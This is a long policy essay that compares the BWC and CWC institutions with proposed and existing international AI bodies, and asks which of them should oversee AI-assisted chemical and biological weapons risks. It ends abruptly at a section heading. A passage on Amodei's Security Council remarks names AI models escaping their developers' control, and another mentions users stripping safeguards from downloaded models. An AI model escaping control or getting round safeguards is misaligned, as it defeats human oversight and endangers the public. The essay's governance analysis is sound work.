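# Should an International AI Agency Oversee Chemical and Biological Weapons Risks?

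## The treaties, their institutions and the meaning of a mandate

An international AI agency would be an intergovernmental body with powers over advanced artificial intelligence. None exists yet. Many of the proposals borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that civilian nuclear material is not used in weapons. Supporters of an AI agency commonly warn that AI could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon.

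The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972, has banned biological and toxin weapons since 1975, and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has banned chemical weapons since 1997. The CWC has a sizeable body to implement it, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, while the BWC has a very small support office in Geneva. If states create an AI agency, they will have to decide whether it should handle AI-assisted chemical and biological weapons itself or leave them to the existing institutions. That choice depends on what those institutions can do today and on which powers people mean by a "mandate".

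### What the two treaties ban

The BWC has only 15 articles, which the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs reprints in *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2024). Under Article I, each member promises never to make, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins unless both the kind and the amount are justified by a peaceful purpose, such as preventing disease or protecting people from it. The article also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. It doesn't list use among the forbidden acts, partly because the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already covered it. This omission matters little in practice, because a state would have to possess these weapons to use them, and Article I forbids that.

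Some of the other articles matter more for AI than their age would suggest:

- Article III forbids members to transfer these weapons to any recipient whatsoever, or to help other states or international organisations acquire them.
- Article IV obliges each member to prohibit and prevent the banned activities on its own territory. The treaty therefore reaches a company or a laboratory only through national law.
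- Article X obliges members to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful biology. Anyone who wants to restrict biological software has to reckon with that duty.
- Article XII requires reviews of the treaty to take new scientific and technological developments into account, so members need no new authority to discuss AI.

The CWC does much the same for chemical weapons and goes further. Its members may not develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use them, and members that owned stockpiles had to declare and destroy them while inspectors watched. The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023. Since then, checks on the civilian chemical industry have made up a larger share of the OPCW's routine work.

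Both treaties define a weapon by the purpose someone has for the material, rather than by a list of forbidden substances. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. Under the CWC, a waterworks may keep tonnes of chlorine to disinfect drinking water, but the same gas is a chemical weapon if someone buys it to hurt people, even though chlorine appears on none of the treaty's three lists of chemicals (the "schedules"). The amount someone holds must also fit the peaceful purpose they give for it.

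The schedules determine which chemicals members must declare and which sites the OPCW routinely inspects. Routine inspections also cover a further category of large plants that make ordinary organic chemicals. The CWC therefore prohibits far more than inspectors routinely look at, and AI could make that difference matter more. In the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a working group of scientific advisers observed that AI tools can help the organisation anticipate threats outside the schedules, but that the same tools could cut the time and expertise someone needs to design a toxic chemical. If someone made a new toxic chemical for use as a weapon, it would be illegal from the start, but it would not appear on any declaration form.

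The criterion also makes it difficult to enforce the treaties by testing AI models, because a test can measure what a model is able to do but not what the person using it intends.

Toxins are poisons made by living things, and both treaties cover them. The overlap is reasonable because toxins come from biology but, like other chemicals, are not alive and cannot spread from person to person. The BWC covers toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", and the CWC's definition of a toxic chemical also applies regardless of origin. Two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin, are on the CWC's strictest schedule.

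The overlap is partly an accident of how the treaties were negotiated. After the Second World War, negotiators handled biological and chemical weapons together for years without reaching agreement. In the late 1960s Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first. BWC members promised in Article IX to keep negotiating on chemical weapons, and those talks took two more decades. As a result, a software tool for designing toxins would concern both an organisation with a large inspectorate and a treaty with no inspectors.

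### Two unequal sets of institutions

The OPCW has three main organs. Every member has a seat in the Conference of the States Parties, which takes the major decisions. An Executive Council of 41 elected members supervises the organisation between sessions. The Technical Secretariat, under a Director-General, does the daily work. Its Verification Division gives the Director-General the means to assess whether members comply, according to the OPCW's job notice *Director, Verification (D-2) (Re-opened)*. A separate Inspectorate Division carries out inspections.

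In November 2025, the OPCW (2025) set its budget for 2026 at €82.9 million, including €33.2 million for verification. It also approved 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027 under Article VI of the CWC, which covers sites that handle chemicals for lawful purposes. The organisation's funds are limited, and the same decision called on 32 members to pay their overdue contributions.

The OPCW has stronger inspection powers than routine visits. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member's territory at short notice, and OPCW teams can investigate alleged chemical attacks. No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, so that power is untested.

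The BWC has no organisation of this kind. Its members hold a review conference roughly every five years, with the tenth due in 2027, and a short meeting every year in between. They decide by consensus, so one objecting member can block almost any decision. The *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (BWC Meeting of States Parties, 2025) records that members failed to agree even on a programme of work or rules of procedure. Negotiations to add verification ran for 24 sessions between 1995 and 2001 without agreement. A working group set up in 2022 is still negotiating on the subject.

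BWC members send each other annual reports, called confidence-building measures, instead of undergoing inspections. The reports cover laboratories and biodefence programmes, disease outbreaks, publication of research, national legislation, past weapons programmes and vaccine plants. The BWC Implementation Support Unit (2024) describes them as the treaty's only reporting mechanism. Many members do not file them. The Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* cites official figures showing that 113 members filed reports and 74 of those kept them restricted. That leaves 39 public reports, from about a fifth of the membership.

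The Implementation Support Unit is the small United Nations office that keeps this system running. It serves as the secretariat for meetings, receives and distributes the annual reports, runs a database that matches offers of assistance with requests, and encourages more states to join. Checking whether a report is true is not among its tasks. Members created the Unit in 2006 and later decided to raise its staff from three to four, as the BWC Implementation Support Unit recounts in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). (The report of the December 2025 meeting names five officers and an intern, so the number of people at work can exceed the number of official posts.)

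A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a Council investigation. The UN Secretary-General has a separate mechanism for investigating alleged attacks.

| | CWC and OPCW | BWC and Implementation Support Unit |
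|---|---|---|
| Members | 193 states | 189 states |
| Staff | About 500 | 4 official posts |
| Annual budget | €82.9 million (2026) | Just over $2.1 million (2024) |
| Inspection powers | Routine visits to declared sites, challenge inspections at short notice, investigations of alleged use | None; members can complain to the Security Council |

The OPCW's budget is more than forty times the size of the BWC's. Almost two-thirds of BWC members pay less than $1,000 a year towards the treaty, so its Implementation Support Unit probably stays small because members have never agreed to give it more to do, rather than because of the cost.

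Size is a poor measure of a treaty's whole effect, though. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), written by someone who has followed these meetings for years, points out that biological weapons did not spread as many commentators feared, and gives the BWC a major share of the credit. That is hard to prove, since nobody can observe the past fifty years without the treaty, but it is a reason not to treat the BWC as worthless because its office is tiny.

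### Where AI comes in

Three kinds of software matter here, and they differ in who builds them, who can access them and who can monitor their use.

General-purpose models are the systems behind chatbots. They can explain a scientific paper, write code, or help a user find out why an experiment failed, in biology and chemistry as readily as in other fields. People either use them through a company's website or app, where the company can refuse requests and keep records, or download them and run them on their own machines, where the company can do neither. The worry is mostly about people with limited training. Specialists use "uplift" to mean how much more a person can do with the model than with other available resources, such as textbooks and a search engine. A model that only repeats what a library offers gives little uplift, even if its answers look alarming.

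Biodesign tools are models trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological parts. Scientists use them to develop vaccines, drugs and enzymes. Their typical user is already a biologist, so the concern is more that an expert could make something new than that a novice could gain basic competence. In August 2026 the chair of the BWC's working group pointed members to reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature, according to CBW Events. Academic groups build many of these tools, and some publish them for anyone to download, so an agency that dealt only with a handful of large AI companies would miss them.

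Chemical synthesis-planning tools suggest ways to make a given molecule. Many work backwards from the target to materials a chemist can buy, a method called retrosynthesis. Drug companies use these tools to save months of trial and error. Some are commercial products and some are open-source. The OPCW's advisers were especially concerned about tools that anyone can use without an identity check.

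Software can produce text and designs, but a weapon must still be physically made. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs notes that a number of experts still see considerable scientific and practical hurdles to making and spreading biological agents, especially for groups without state backing. Automation may lower some of those hurdles, because laboratories that run experiments by robot, sometimes for remote customers, reduce the need for hands-on skill. The OPCW's advisers found that such laboratories are still used mostly in advanced research, but they expect the laboratories to become more common and think this could change the signs inspectors use to recognise suspicious activity.

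The BWC's drafters did not have AI in mind, and whether a computer program can count as "equipment" under Article I is a legal question. In practice, inspectors know how to visit a factory and compare its stocks with its paperwork, but they can't check a downloaded model this way because there is no physical stock to count.

### What a mandate can contain

A mandate is the set of tasks and powers that states give an international body, either in its founding treaty or by a later decision. States created the BWC's Implementation Support Unit by a later decision, for example, and the treaty's text does not mention it. People who argue over whether an AI agency should have "a mandate" for chemical and biological risks often mean different things by the phrase, which can refer to at least six powers.

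Monitoring means gathering and analysing information about what new models can do, who has access to them and what has gone wrong. Nobody has to obey a monitor, so states tend to accept this power most easily. The OPCW's advisers recommended a good deal of monitoring, including regular assessments of AI, a list of companies that sell synthesis-planning tools, and indicators to help national authorities recognise misuse.

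Setting standards means writing the rules or tests that others apply. It can work without legal force. For example, companies that make DNA to order have formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to screen their customers' orders under a common protocol. But a company that would rather not screen can stay out.

Testing a model means finding out how much uplift it gives or which dangerous tasks it can do. The tester needs access to the model, ideally with its safeguards off as well as on, specialists who know enough about weapons to judge the answers, and secure premises to store the results. Neither the OPCW nor the BWC's institutions do this for AI developers. Testing is also the power for which AI expertise and weapons expertise are hardest to separate, because someone has to run the model and someone has to decide whether its output is dangerous.

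Licensing means a developer needs permission before training, releasing or selling a model. Of the six powers, it burdens companies most, and international bodies rarely hold it. Neither treaty gives an international official the power to license a laboratory or a chemical plant, so members do that under their own laws. Civil aviation is similar in that an international organisation sets standards and national authorities license pilots and aircraft.

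Inspecting means visiting a site, or examining its records and equipment, to check whether the operator's declarations are true. For AI, the site might be a data centre, a developer's offices or an automated laboratory. The OPCW can inspect chemical sites, but its routine inspections do not currently cover AI companies that handle no chemicals.

International bodies are weakest at enforcement, which means penalizing whoever breaks the rules. The OPCW's Conference can suspend a member's rights, as it did with Syria in 2021, and can refer grave cases to the United Nations. BWC members can only take a complaint to the Security Council. Neither treaty body can directly sanction a private developer, which leaves punishment to the country where the developer operates.

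An institution can have the power to inspect, license, set standards or impose sanctions without having the others. The OPCW inspects but does not license. Gene synthesis companies set a standard that no outside inspector enforces. The IAEA has inspectors but must refer serious violations to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions but has no standing staff of weapons inspectors. An AI agency could similarly test models and publish the results without the power to block a release, so a company could launch a product despite a damning report.

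Some combinations make more sense than others. A licensing body that cannot test models would have to trust developers' accounts of them, and inspectors would need agreed standards to judge what they find. Monitoring is about the only one of the six that is useful by itself, which may be why cautious institutions start with it.

Permission to use AI is also different from power over AI, though public debate tends to confuse the two. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by building an AI verification system. Such a system might compare members' annual reports, scan scientific papers and procurement notices, and flag odd patterns for a human analyst. The Georgetown Security Studies Review article argues that this could improve the information members have, but that software cannot create a verification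 regime that members have not agreed to. That seems right. Even if the system worked perfectly, it would monitor states and give nobody authority over the companies and universities that build AI models.

### The four positions

The main positions differ in how they distribute the six powers:

- Under a direct mandate, the AI agency would itself oversee AI-related chemical and biological weapons risks, from testing models to acting on the results.
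- Under deferral, the AI agency would leave those risks to the OPCW and the BWC's institutions, which states would presumably have to strengthen for the job.
- Under a divided mandate, the AI agency would examine the models while the treaty bodies judged whether the findings raise a weapons question.
- On the remaining view, national authorities should do most of the work, or states should create a separate agency for biological risks, so that neither an AI agency nor the present treaty bodies would take the lead.

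## Proposals for an international AI body

Few people who have proposed an international AI body chose among these four positions. Several named chemical and biological weapons as a danger but did not make their proposed institution, or anyone else, responsible for it. Others used "weapon" to mean something different, such as a drone that picks its own targets. Two new international AI bodies now exist, one led by China and one inside the United Nations, but neither has inspectors or any known power over developers.

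### Two agencies on the nuclear model

Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, drew up one of the earliest detailed designs for an international AI body in *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (2021). He called this hypothetical body the International Artificial Intelligence Agency.

The proposed agency would copy the bargain behind the IAEA, under which states without nuclear weapons gained access to civilian nuclear technology in return for promising not to build the bomb. An AI agency might spread the benefits of AI in exchange for limits on dangerous uses. Its remit would be narrow, because he considered comprehensive global regulation of AI unrealistic and probably undesirable. Its structure would draw on the IAEA's board, a subset of member states that meets five times a year and supervises the agency more closely than an annual conference could. Industry, academics and activists would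 take some part, but the agency's authority would come from states.

The agency would set standards, share information about rogue AI systems and act as the contact point in an emergency. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, states agreed by treaty to notify the IAEA of serious nuclear accidents. He expected states to accept a similar duty for AI after the first true AI emergency, if not before. Like the IAEA, the agency could not punish anyone itself.

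Most of this would serve a few prohibitions he calls red lines. These include bans on lethal autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control and on AI systems that nobody can control or contain. He would also require states to prevent the use of any AI system that investigators could not trace to an owner, operator or manufacturer.

The red lines for Chesterman's proposed agency do not cover chemical or biological weapons. He brings in the BWC and the CWC mainly to answer a sceptic who doubts that states would ever give up a weapon that offers a military advantage. He replies that states did so in those two treaties and could do it again for autonomous weapons. His concern is with AI systems that are themselves weapons, so his agency would have no particular duty to deal with a nerve agent that a chemist designed with help from software. He was writing in April 2021, before chatbots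 were in wide use, which probably explains the gap. States could add a red line on weapons design without changing the agency's structure.

In *AI Needs UN Oversight*, published by Project Syndicate in April 2024, the Swiss ethicist Peter Kirchschläger argued for a UN agency called the International Data-Based Systems Agency. It would promote safe, secure and peaceful uses of AI and ensure that AI systems respect human rights. It would also have a role in licensing, helping decide which AI products may go on the market. As a UN agency, it would presumably be open to all UN members.

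His statement of the agency's purpose mentions peace and human rights but does not single out any class of weapon. A body with a say over market approval could in principle reject a model that gave too much help with a biological weapon, if the approval criteria included such a test. This power would be weaker over models that developers give away, since an academic group that posts a biodesign tool online may never apply for market approval.

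Neither agency exists, and both remain proposals by individual scholars.

### Standards and certificates

In July 2023 Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, took a different approach and asked which jobs the world might need someone to do. The eleven authors included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They grouped the jobs into four possible institutions:

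- A Commission on Frontier AI would gather experts to establish what is known about the technology's benefits and risks, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help states apply them and perhaps check compliance.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or build advanced AI and share it with countries that could not otherwise get it.
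- An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers the computing power and model access to work on safety together, on the pattern of the physics laboratory CERN.

The paper doesn't argue that this is the best grouping. It leaves open which states should be members and whether they should create new bodies or adapt old ones. It suggests that broad membership helps with long-term consensus, but that a small group of leading AI states may have to deal with urgent risks first.

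The Governance Organization comes closest to an international AI agency. Its monitoring could range from asking states to report on themselves to inspecting large data centres. More intrusive monitoring will be harder to agree on. The paper cites the two weapons treaties as evidence, since negotiating verification was difficult for the CWC and failed for the BWC.

They take the weapons risk seriously. Chemistry and synthetic biology appear on their list of capabilities that malicious people could misuse, and they note that AI systems can already invent or reinvent dangerous chemicals. But they allocate the work only in a footnote. Rules for developing AI responsibly, they write, would come on top of measures aimed at specific "downstream" problems, and the footnote gives the chemical and biological weapons treaties as an example of such measures. (The other example is the European Union's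 law on online platforms, for disinformation.)

Of all the proposals, the one from Ho and colleagues comes closest to a division of labour, in which an AI body would oversee how companies build and release models and the treaties would cover weapons. But the idea appears in a one-line footnote that leaves out how the arrangement would work, including who would decide that a worrying test result had become a weapons matter and whom the AI body would then contact. In biology, the relevant treaty is the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which has no inspectors to send. Ho and colleagues also define advanced AI as highly capable and general-purpose, so most biodesign tools would fall outside the AI body's remit.

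A month later an overlapping group chose a single design and worked it out in detail. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. It would work like this:

1. The organisation writes minimum safety standards together with national regulators.
2. Each country puts the standards into its own law, and its own regulator supervises the companies.
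3. The organisation checks whether the country's laws and enforcement are good enough, and certifies the country if they are.
4. Certified countries refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified ones. They may also refuse to sell them specialised chips.

Civil aviation works in much the same way. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well states oversee their airlines, and the United States can ban the airlines of a country that falls short. The proposal would go further by making the trade restrictions a condition of certification. A government would then have to change its own law to go easy on an offender, whereas under most treaties it has to take action to punish one.

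The standards might require countries to license the development and deployment of the largest models, the companies that train them and big data centres. The proposal gives 10^24 floating-point operations, or arithmetic steps, in training as an example of a threshold for models. Regulators would probably keep adjusting the number. Such a threshold is a poor measure of weapons risk, because a fairly small model trained on the right biological data could pose a greater risk than a large one trained on ordinary text.

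National regulators would carry out inspections because international officials working inside the leading laboratories might learn technical secrets and pass them on, as people believe happened at the IAEA. Smaller countries could still invite the organisation to monitor their companies for them. Trager and colleagues are undecided on its legal form, because the Security Council's five permanent members have diverging interests in AI. The organisation could be a UN body, an independent non-profit or a partnership with companies, and its board might reserve seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries.

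Proponents of certification cite the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' rules against money laundering, as evidence that it can work. The share of countries complying with the task force's recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent by 2022. Money laundering itself is harder to measure than compliance, and the proponents admit that nobody can easily tell whether it has fallen.

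The paper mentions biological and chemical agents early on as a reason for international action, because someone could release an agent far from where AI helped design it. They get little attention after that. The proposed organisation has no weapons task, and the OPCW and the BWC have no part in the scheme. The paper does cite the Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinate their export controls on materials useful for chemical and biological weapons. The group's lists already cover ordinary industrial chemicals, laboratory equipment and some related software, which suggests that export controls can work for goods with many innocent uses.

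A weapons standard would fit easily into this design. According to the proposal, an international body could set rules for testing whether a model gives instructions for terrorism, and would learn few commercial secrets in doing so. But the scheme covers only civilian AI, not systems that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services. It would therefore miss a state weapons programme that used its own AI, and state programmes are what the BWC and the CWC were mainly written to prevent.

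No government has set up the certification body, nor any of the four institutions that Ho and colleagues described.

### The United Nations panel

The UN's own work led to a smaller step, an advisory body on AI. Secretary-General António Guterres first raised the idea in 2020, and the body began work in October 2023. Its members served as individuals rather than for their employers or governments. Its final report, the United Nations' *治理人工智能，助力造福人类* (2024), appeared in English as *Governing AI for Humanity*. The report represents a majority consensus, and the body did not expect every member to endorse every point.

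The members made seven recommendations: a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue between governments, an exchange for technical standards, a training network, a global fund, a data framework and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. They did not recommend an agency, but they accepted that states might one day need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. None of the seven recommendations would give any body a task concerning chemical or biological weapons.

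In August 2025 the General Assembly acted on two of these ideas by adopting Resolution 79/325, which created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts, who again serve as individuals. Each year they summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The summary may inform policy but may not prescribe it.

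The panel has only one of the six powers that a mandate can contain, which is monitoring. Even that power is weak, because its members review published evidence and have no right to examine a company's models. The Assembly also confined the panel to non-military AI, which would seem to include a criminal's misuse of a commercial chatbot but not the work of a state's weapons laboratory. The panel could therefore report on biological uplift, but the resolution does not call for it.

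### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and President Xi Jinping presented it at a large AI conference the next day. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported that he called it a response to the needs of the Global South (*Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, but WAICO is independent of the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026).

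The founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization are China, 12 other Asian states, 10 African states, and Brazil, Venezuela, Cuba, Russia, Belarus and Serbia, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026). Neither the United States nor any European Union member is among them. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, bringing the total to at least 34 (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). When China first proposed the organisation, a Chinese diplomat promised that any willing government could join and that it would begin with technical and ethical guidelines (Outlook Business, *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*).

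The functions announced since then are similarly modest. The RCC, a grouping of communications authorities from former Soviet states, lists three main ones: harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work with one another and supporting open-source AI. The list does not include inspection, licensing or testing of models. Support for open-source software could complicate weapons control, since nobody can take back a biodesign tool once people have downloaded it.

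There is also no sign of a weapons clause. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), summarised the agreement's aims as international cooperation, global governance and the development of AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The summary does not mention weapons, but it is short and could have left out a clause, so it is weaker evidence than the treaty itself would be.

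WAICO therefore exists and states have signed up to it, though treaties of this kind usually bind a country only once it has ratified them. Its members could later decide to give it more powers, but even then it would have little control over the American companies that build the most capable models.

### Three calls in the autumn of 2026

On 16 September 2026, one of the candidates to succeed António Guterres as UN Secretary-General called for AI regulation similar to that of nuclear weapons, according to the AFP report *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026), published in Digital Journal.

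The comparison could refer to several kinds of agreement. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep their weapons and requires the others to accept inspections, while separate agreements ban nuclear tests or limit the arsenals of particular countries. The members and powers of an AI agreement would depend on which of these it followed. The Chemical Weapons Convention may be a better parallel, because it holds every member to the same rules and its inspectors routinely visit private companies that make chemicals for peaceful purposes. A Secretary-General can only propose such a system, because only states can create one.

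A week later Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, spoke to the Security Council by video. France had convened the meeting, the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*). Amodei asked the Council to start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He considered two risks serious enough for the Council to address, rather than leaving them to economic or technology ministries alone: misuse by people such as bioterrorists, and models that escape their developers' control.

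This is the only proposal centred on a prohibition of biological weapons. It is unclear what the ban would add, because Article I of the BWC already forbids members to make biological weapons by any method, including with AI. Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, also covers terrorists, at least on paper, by obliging all states to outlaw the making of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by private groups. The ban would add something new if it put a duty on AI developers, such as not releasing a model that gives serious help with a weapon. Someone would then have to test the models, and the ban would not by itself provide for that testing.

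Stanciuc also reports Amodei as saying that Anthropic tests every model for dangerous capabilities in areas such as biology and publishes the results. A duty to test would therefore cost his company less than it would cost a rival that does no testing. This is a reason to look closely at the proposal's wording, though not an argument against the idea. His example leaves out chemical weapons. The proposal is still a request, and because a guest speaker cannot put a resolution to the vote, a government would have to take it up. Any of the five permanent members could then veto it.

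Guterres made the broadest appeal of the three. On 23 November he called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He spoke of AI risks in general, so governments would still have to decide what the framework covers and who provides the oversight. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so the deadline will fall under his successor. The deadline is in the same year as the BWC's next review conference, so governments could be discussing AI and biological weapons in two separate negotiations at once.

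### The proposals side by side

| Body or proposal | Main powers | Members | Chemical and biological weapons | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | Yearly review of research | 40 experts serving as individuals | No specific task; military AI excluded | Exists |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Technical standards, shared access, support for open-source AI | At least 34 signatory states | None in the official summary | Exists; agreement signed July 2026 |
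| UN advisory body's report, 2024 | Recommendations only | Experts serving as individuals | No task in its seven recommendations | Work finished; panel and dialogue adopted |
| International Artificial Intelligence Agency, 2021 | Standards, information sharing, emergency contact | States, with a small board | A precedent for giving up weapons | Proposed |
| Four institutions for advanced AI, 2023 | Research, standards, possibly monitoring | Left open | Named as a risk; treaties treated as separate measures | Proposed |
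| International AI Organization, 2023 | Standards, certification of countries | States; legal form left open | Named as a risk; no task | Proposed |
| International Data-Based Systems Agency, 2024 | A say in market approval | Presumably all UN members | Not named in its stated purpose | Proposed |
| Candidate's call, September 2026 | Regulation akin to that of nuclear weapons | Not settled | Comparison is with nuclear weapons | Campaign proposal |
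| Amodei's request, September 2026 | A ban | All states, if the Council made it binding | Biological weapons only | Requested |
| Guterres's call, November 2026 | A framework with independent oversight | All countries | AI risks in general | Called for, with a one-year deadline |

The existing bodies have the weakest powers. The UN panel can describe dangers and WAICO can write guidelines, but from what is known of their functions, neither could require a company to submit a model for testing. Licensing, certification and inspection of data centres appear only in proposals.

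The proposals that describe an institution in the most detail give the least attention to chemical and biological weapons. The two 2023 papers cite the danger of these weapons as a reason for international action, but the bodies they propose have no weapons task. The one proposal that focuses on biological weapons does not include an institution. Chemical weapons get even less attention, although the OPCW is much the stronger of the two treaty bodies. Only the footnote by Ho and colleagues connects an AI body to the treaties.

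Developers already test their models for dangerous biological knowledge, so an international AI agency with a general duty to protect public safety would have to deal with the subject almost immediately. If its founding treaty did not mention chemical or biological weapons, the agency would probably end up with a direct mandate over them by default, and with no rule on when to involve the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague or the Biological Weapons Convention's support unit in Geneva. Proposals that don't mention these weapons therefore shouldn't be read as support for deferring to those bodies.

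## The case for a direct mandate

No one seems to have published a complete argument that an international AI agency should oversee AI-related chemical and biological weapons risks. Scientists, company heads and governments have stated parts of it, usually while arguing for something else, such as a national testing law. Together, the parts make roughly this case. The best place to stop misuse is at the model's developer, and neither weapons treaty gives an international body authority over developers. For biological weapons, there is no inspectorate that could do the job instead. Much of the feared misuse would come from individuals and small groups, whereas the treaties bind states. One examination of a model can cover several dangers. An AI agency that had to ignore the catastrophe people mention most often would lack a core purpose.

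The nearest thing to a public endorsement of a direct mandate comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* lists things that no AI system should do, including substantially increasing anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction or violate the biological or chemical weapons convention. The later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* proposes an international body that could set standards and use verification methods, with penalties such as loss of market access. But developers would have to show their domestic authorities, not the international body, that their systems stay within the red lines, so even this proposal falls short of a direct mandate.

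### The developer as the point of control

A company trains and tests a model and adds safeguards before releasing it. Until then, one organisation normally holds every copy and can change, delay or cancel the model. After release, millions of people may use it, and nobody can recall it if the company has published its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system). One decision before release can therefore prevent more harm than many inspections afterwards.

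International officials have no part in that decision today. Tech Policy Press' *The world has arms control regimes* objects that AI companies do not answer to arms control regimes and have the strongest competitive reasons to avoid any rule that binds them more tightly than their rivals. Outside control looks feasible at this stage. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy advanced models in ways that independent auditors can check.

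The further argument for an AI agency with a weapons mandate is a reconstruction, and it is only partly sound. Both treaties require their members to pass national laws, so a government could regulate an AI company under its existing duties without waiting for a new agency. International inspectors already visit private chemical plants under the CWC, which shows that a weapons treaty can reach companies if states want it to. Supporters of the mandate can fairly say that states have not extended either treaty to AI developers, and that doing so would turn the OPCW into a rather different organisation.

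The argument also does not fully justify a direct mandate. It shows that some body should have authority over developers before release, but that body could still get its advice on weapons from others.

### No biological inspectorate to defer to

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons for AI from five arms control arrangements: the IAEA, the START nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow, the OPCW, the BWC and the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which governments coordinate export controls. It concludes that agreements need robust verification, and its main example of what happens without it is the BWC. Despite having signed that treaty, the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, which operated from 1973 to 1991 and employed more than 50,000 people. Western governments learned how large it was only after two insiders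 defected, in 1989 and 1992.

An AI agency that deferred on biological weapons would be relying on an office with a handful of staff and no power to verify anything. The AI verification system that President Trump promised in 2025 might one day change this, but The Trench's *A very thin gruel indeed* pointed out that the announcement lacked detail.

Biopreparat is a weak argument for an AI agency, though, because it was a state laboratory programme that inspectors of AI developers would have had no reason to visit. An AI agency would instead examine models for biological danger, which no international body does.

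States also deliberately left the BWC without inspectors. The United States rejected a draft verification protocol in 2001. Wasil and colleagues report that it was concerned about companies' proprietary information and thought the measures would not work, because a violator could still "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities", as the American ambassador put it. AI developers also guard their secrets closely, so an AI agency should expect the same objection about proprietary information.

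None of this helps with chemical weapons, which already have a working inspectorate. A direct mandate over chemistry needs a separate argument, and there is little published argument for it. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025), a review of AI in chemistry, comes closest. It proposes oversight of "advanced chemical models", a narrow class that could include models trained on especially sensitive data. It also proposes an international AI oversight organisation that could require advance approval for high-risk research, much as ethics boards do in medicine. Combining the two proposals would give an AI body a direct role in chemistry.

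Supporters could add that AI companies neglect chemical weapons. According to Tech Policy Press, the companies publish tests of whether their models could enable a pandemic, while chemical attacks get much less systematic attention even though a motivated person could carry one out more easily. That is a good reason to examine chemical risks more closely, but the OPCW could do this.

### Individuals and small groups

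At the Security Council, Dario Amodei gave bioterrorists as his example of misuse. Bioterrorists have signed no treaty, and under the present rules national police have to find them, perhaps with no leads until the terrorists buy materials or make a mistake.

A company that runs a chatbot is better placed because it can turn such a person away. An agency that set rules for these companies could change what millions of strangers can obtain from a model without identifying any of them. This reasoning is again a reconstruction. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Amodei also asked the Council for systems that let states assess models and verify commitments, and for common testing standards with a way to notify others of serious incidents. These requests go further than his proposed ban and imply that someone must do the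 testing, but Xinhua does not name an agency to do it.

States would create the AI agency by treaty too, and it would normally reach a company through that company's government. The contrast between treaties that bind states and an agency that deals with individuals is therefore weaker than it sounds. The more useful difference is in what governments would have to regulate. The weapons treaties require them to stop people from making or possessing a weapon. An AI agreement would also require them to control a service that a would-be attacker might use long before having a weapon.

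This approach works only while the company runs the model. People who download a model can remove its safeguards, a risk that the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), from nine governments and nine companies, acknowledged in November. The approach also does nothing about a state that builds weapons with its own military AI. The argument from non-state misuse therefore applies well to the large commercial chatbots, where the typical worry is a novice, but poorly to most of the rest of the problem.

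### One examination for several dangers

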